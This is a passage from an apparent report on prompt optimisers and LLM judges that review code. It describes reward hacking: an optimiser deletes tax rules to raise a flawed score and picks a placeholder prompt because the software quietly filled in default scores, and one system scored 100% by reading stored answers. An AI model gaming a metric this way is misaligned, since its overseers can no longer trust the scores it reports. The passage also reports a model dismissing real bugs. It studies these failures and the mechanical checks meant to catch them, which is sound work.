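A wrong label did more lasting damage. A data-processing fault labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The reviewer correctly reported the omission, but the system counted the report as a false positive. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the reviewer's prompt, which improved the score. An automatically maintained pitfall list could go wrong in the same way. If a judge correctly rejects a faulty program that the benchmark labels correct, the system will record the rejection as a false complaint and may add an exclusion to prevent it.

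The scoring code caused another failure. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge's answers became unreadable. The software silently substituted a score of 3 for each one. Because 3 was closer on average to the reference scores than the judge's real answers had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the prompt with the placeholder.

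Rewriting the scoring guide four times didn't improve the judge's agreement with the reference scores. Putting the reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, although a model had produced most of those reference scores.

Wahi responded by letting mechanical checks reject a change even if models approve it. The checks limit the size of each edit, confirm that the prompt still produces readable output and reverse any change that lowers the score. They include impossible test cases, so a perfect score reveals cheating. One system that had scored 100% by reading stored answers scored 68.1% without access to them.

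In about 50 rounds, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed an LLM reviewer and then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Some of the other rejections were avoidable, because the optimiser's written instructions allowed more examples than the mechanical check did. This field report covers one family of models, uses mostly small test sets, and does not compare the system with a version that lacks the checks.

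### Claims that no tool can settle

The six kinds of false complaint differ in how far a tool can check them.

| Kind of complaint | Check outside the prompt |
|---|---|
| Code misread | Compare the quotation with the file, then use a compiler or analyser |
| Language rule misapplied | Compile or simulate a small example |
| Unseen context assumed missing | Search the project for the definition and analyse both parts together |
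| Runtime failure imagined | Run the submitted program on the input the judge names |
| Efficiency or style treated as correctness | Compare the outputs of the original and the judge's fix |
| Requirement invented | Find the sentence the judge relies on, then have a person read it |

Simulating the Verilog multiplier with 11 and a shift of three places would have given 88 and disproved the judge's claim that it loses bits. This kind of test doesn't work for most complaints about requirements. A program can confirm that a sentence the judge quotes appears in the task, but not that the judge has understood it.

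Tests don't remove this difficulty, because each test depends on how its writer interpreted the requirement. The benchmark test that required nine dates when the task called for ten would have confirmed a false complaint.

A second model can read a requirement, but it may make the same mistake as the first. Liu and Gao's DeepSeek model failed to refute about a quarter of the false assurances, even when explicitly asked to check. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 overruled the analyser and dismissed four real bugs, and three of those errors were about how C handles integers. Another model trained on similar text could easily make the same errors, but a compiler or a test run would not.
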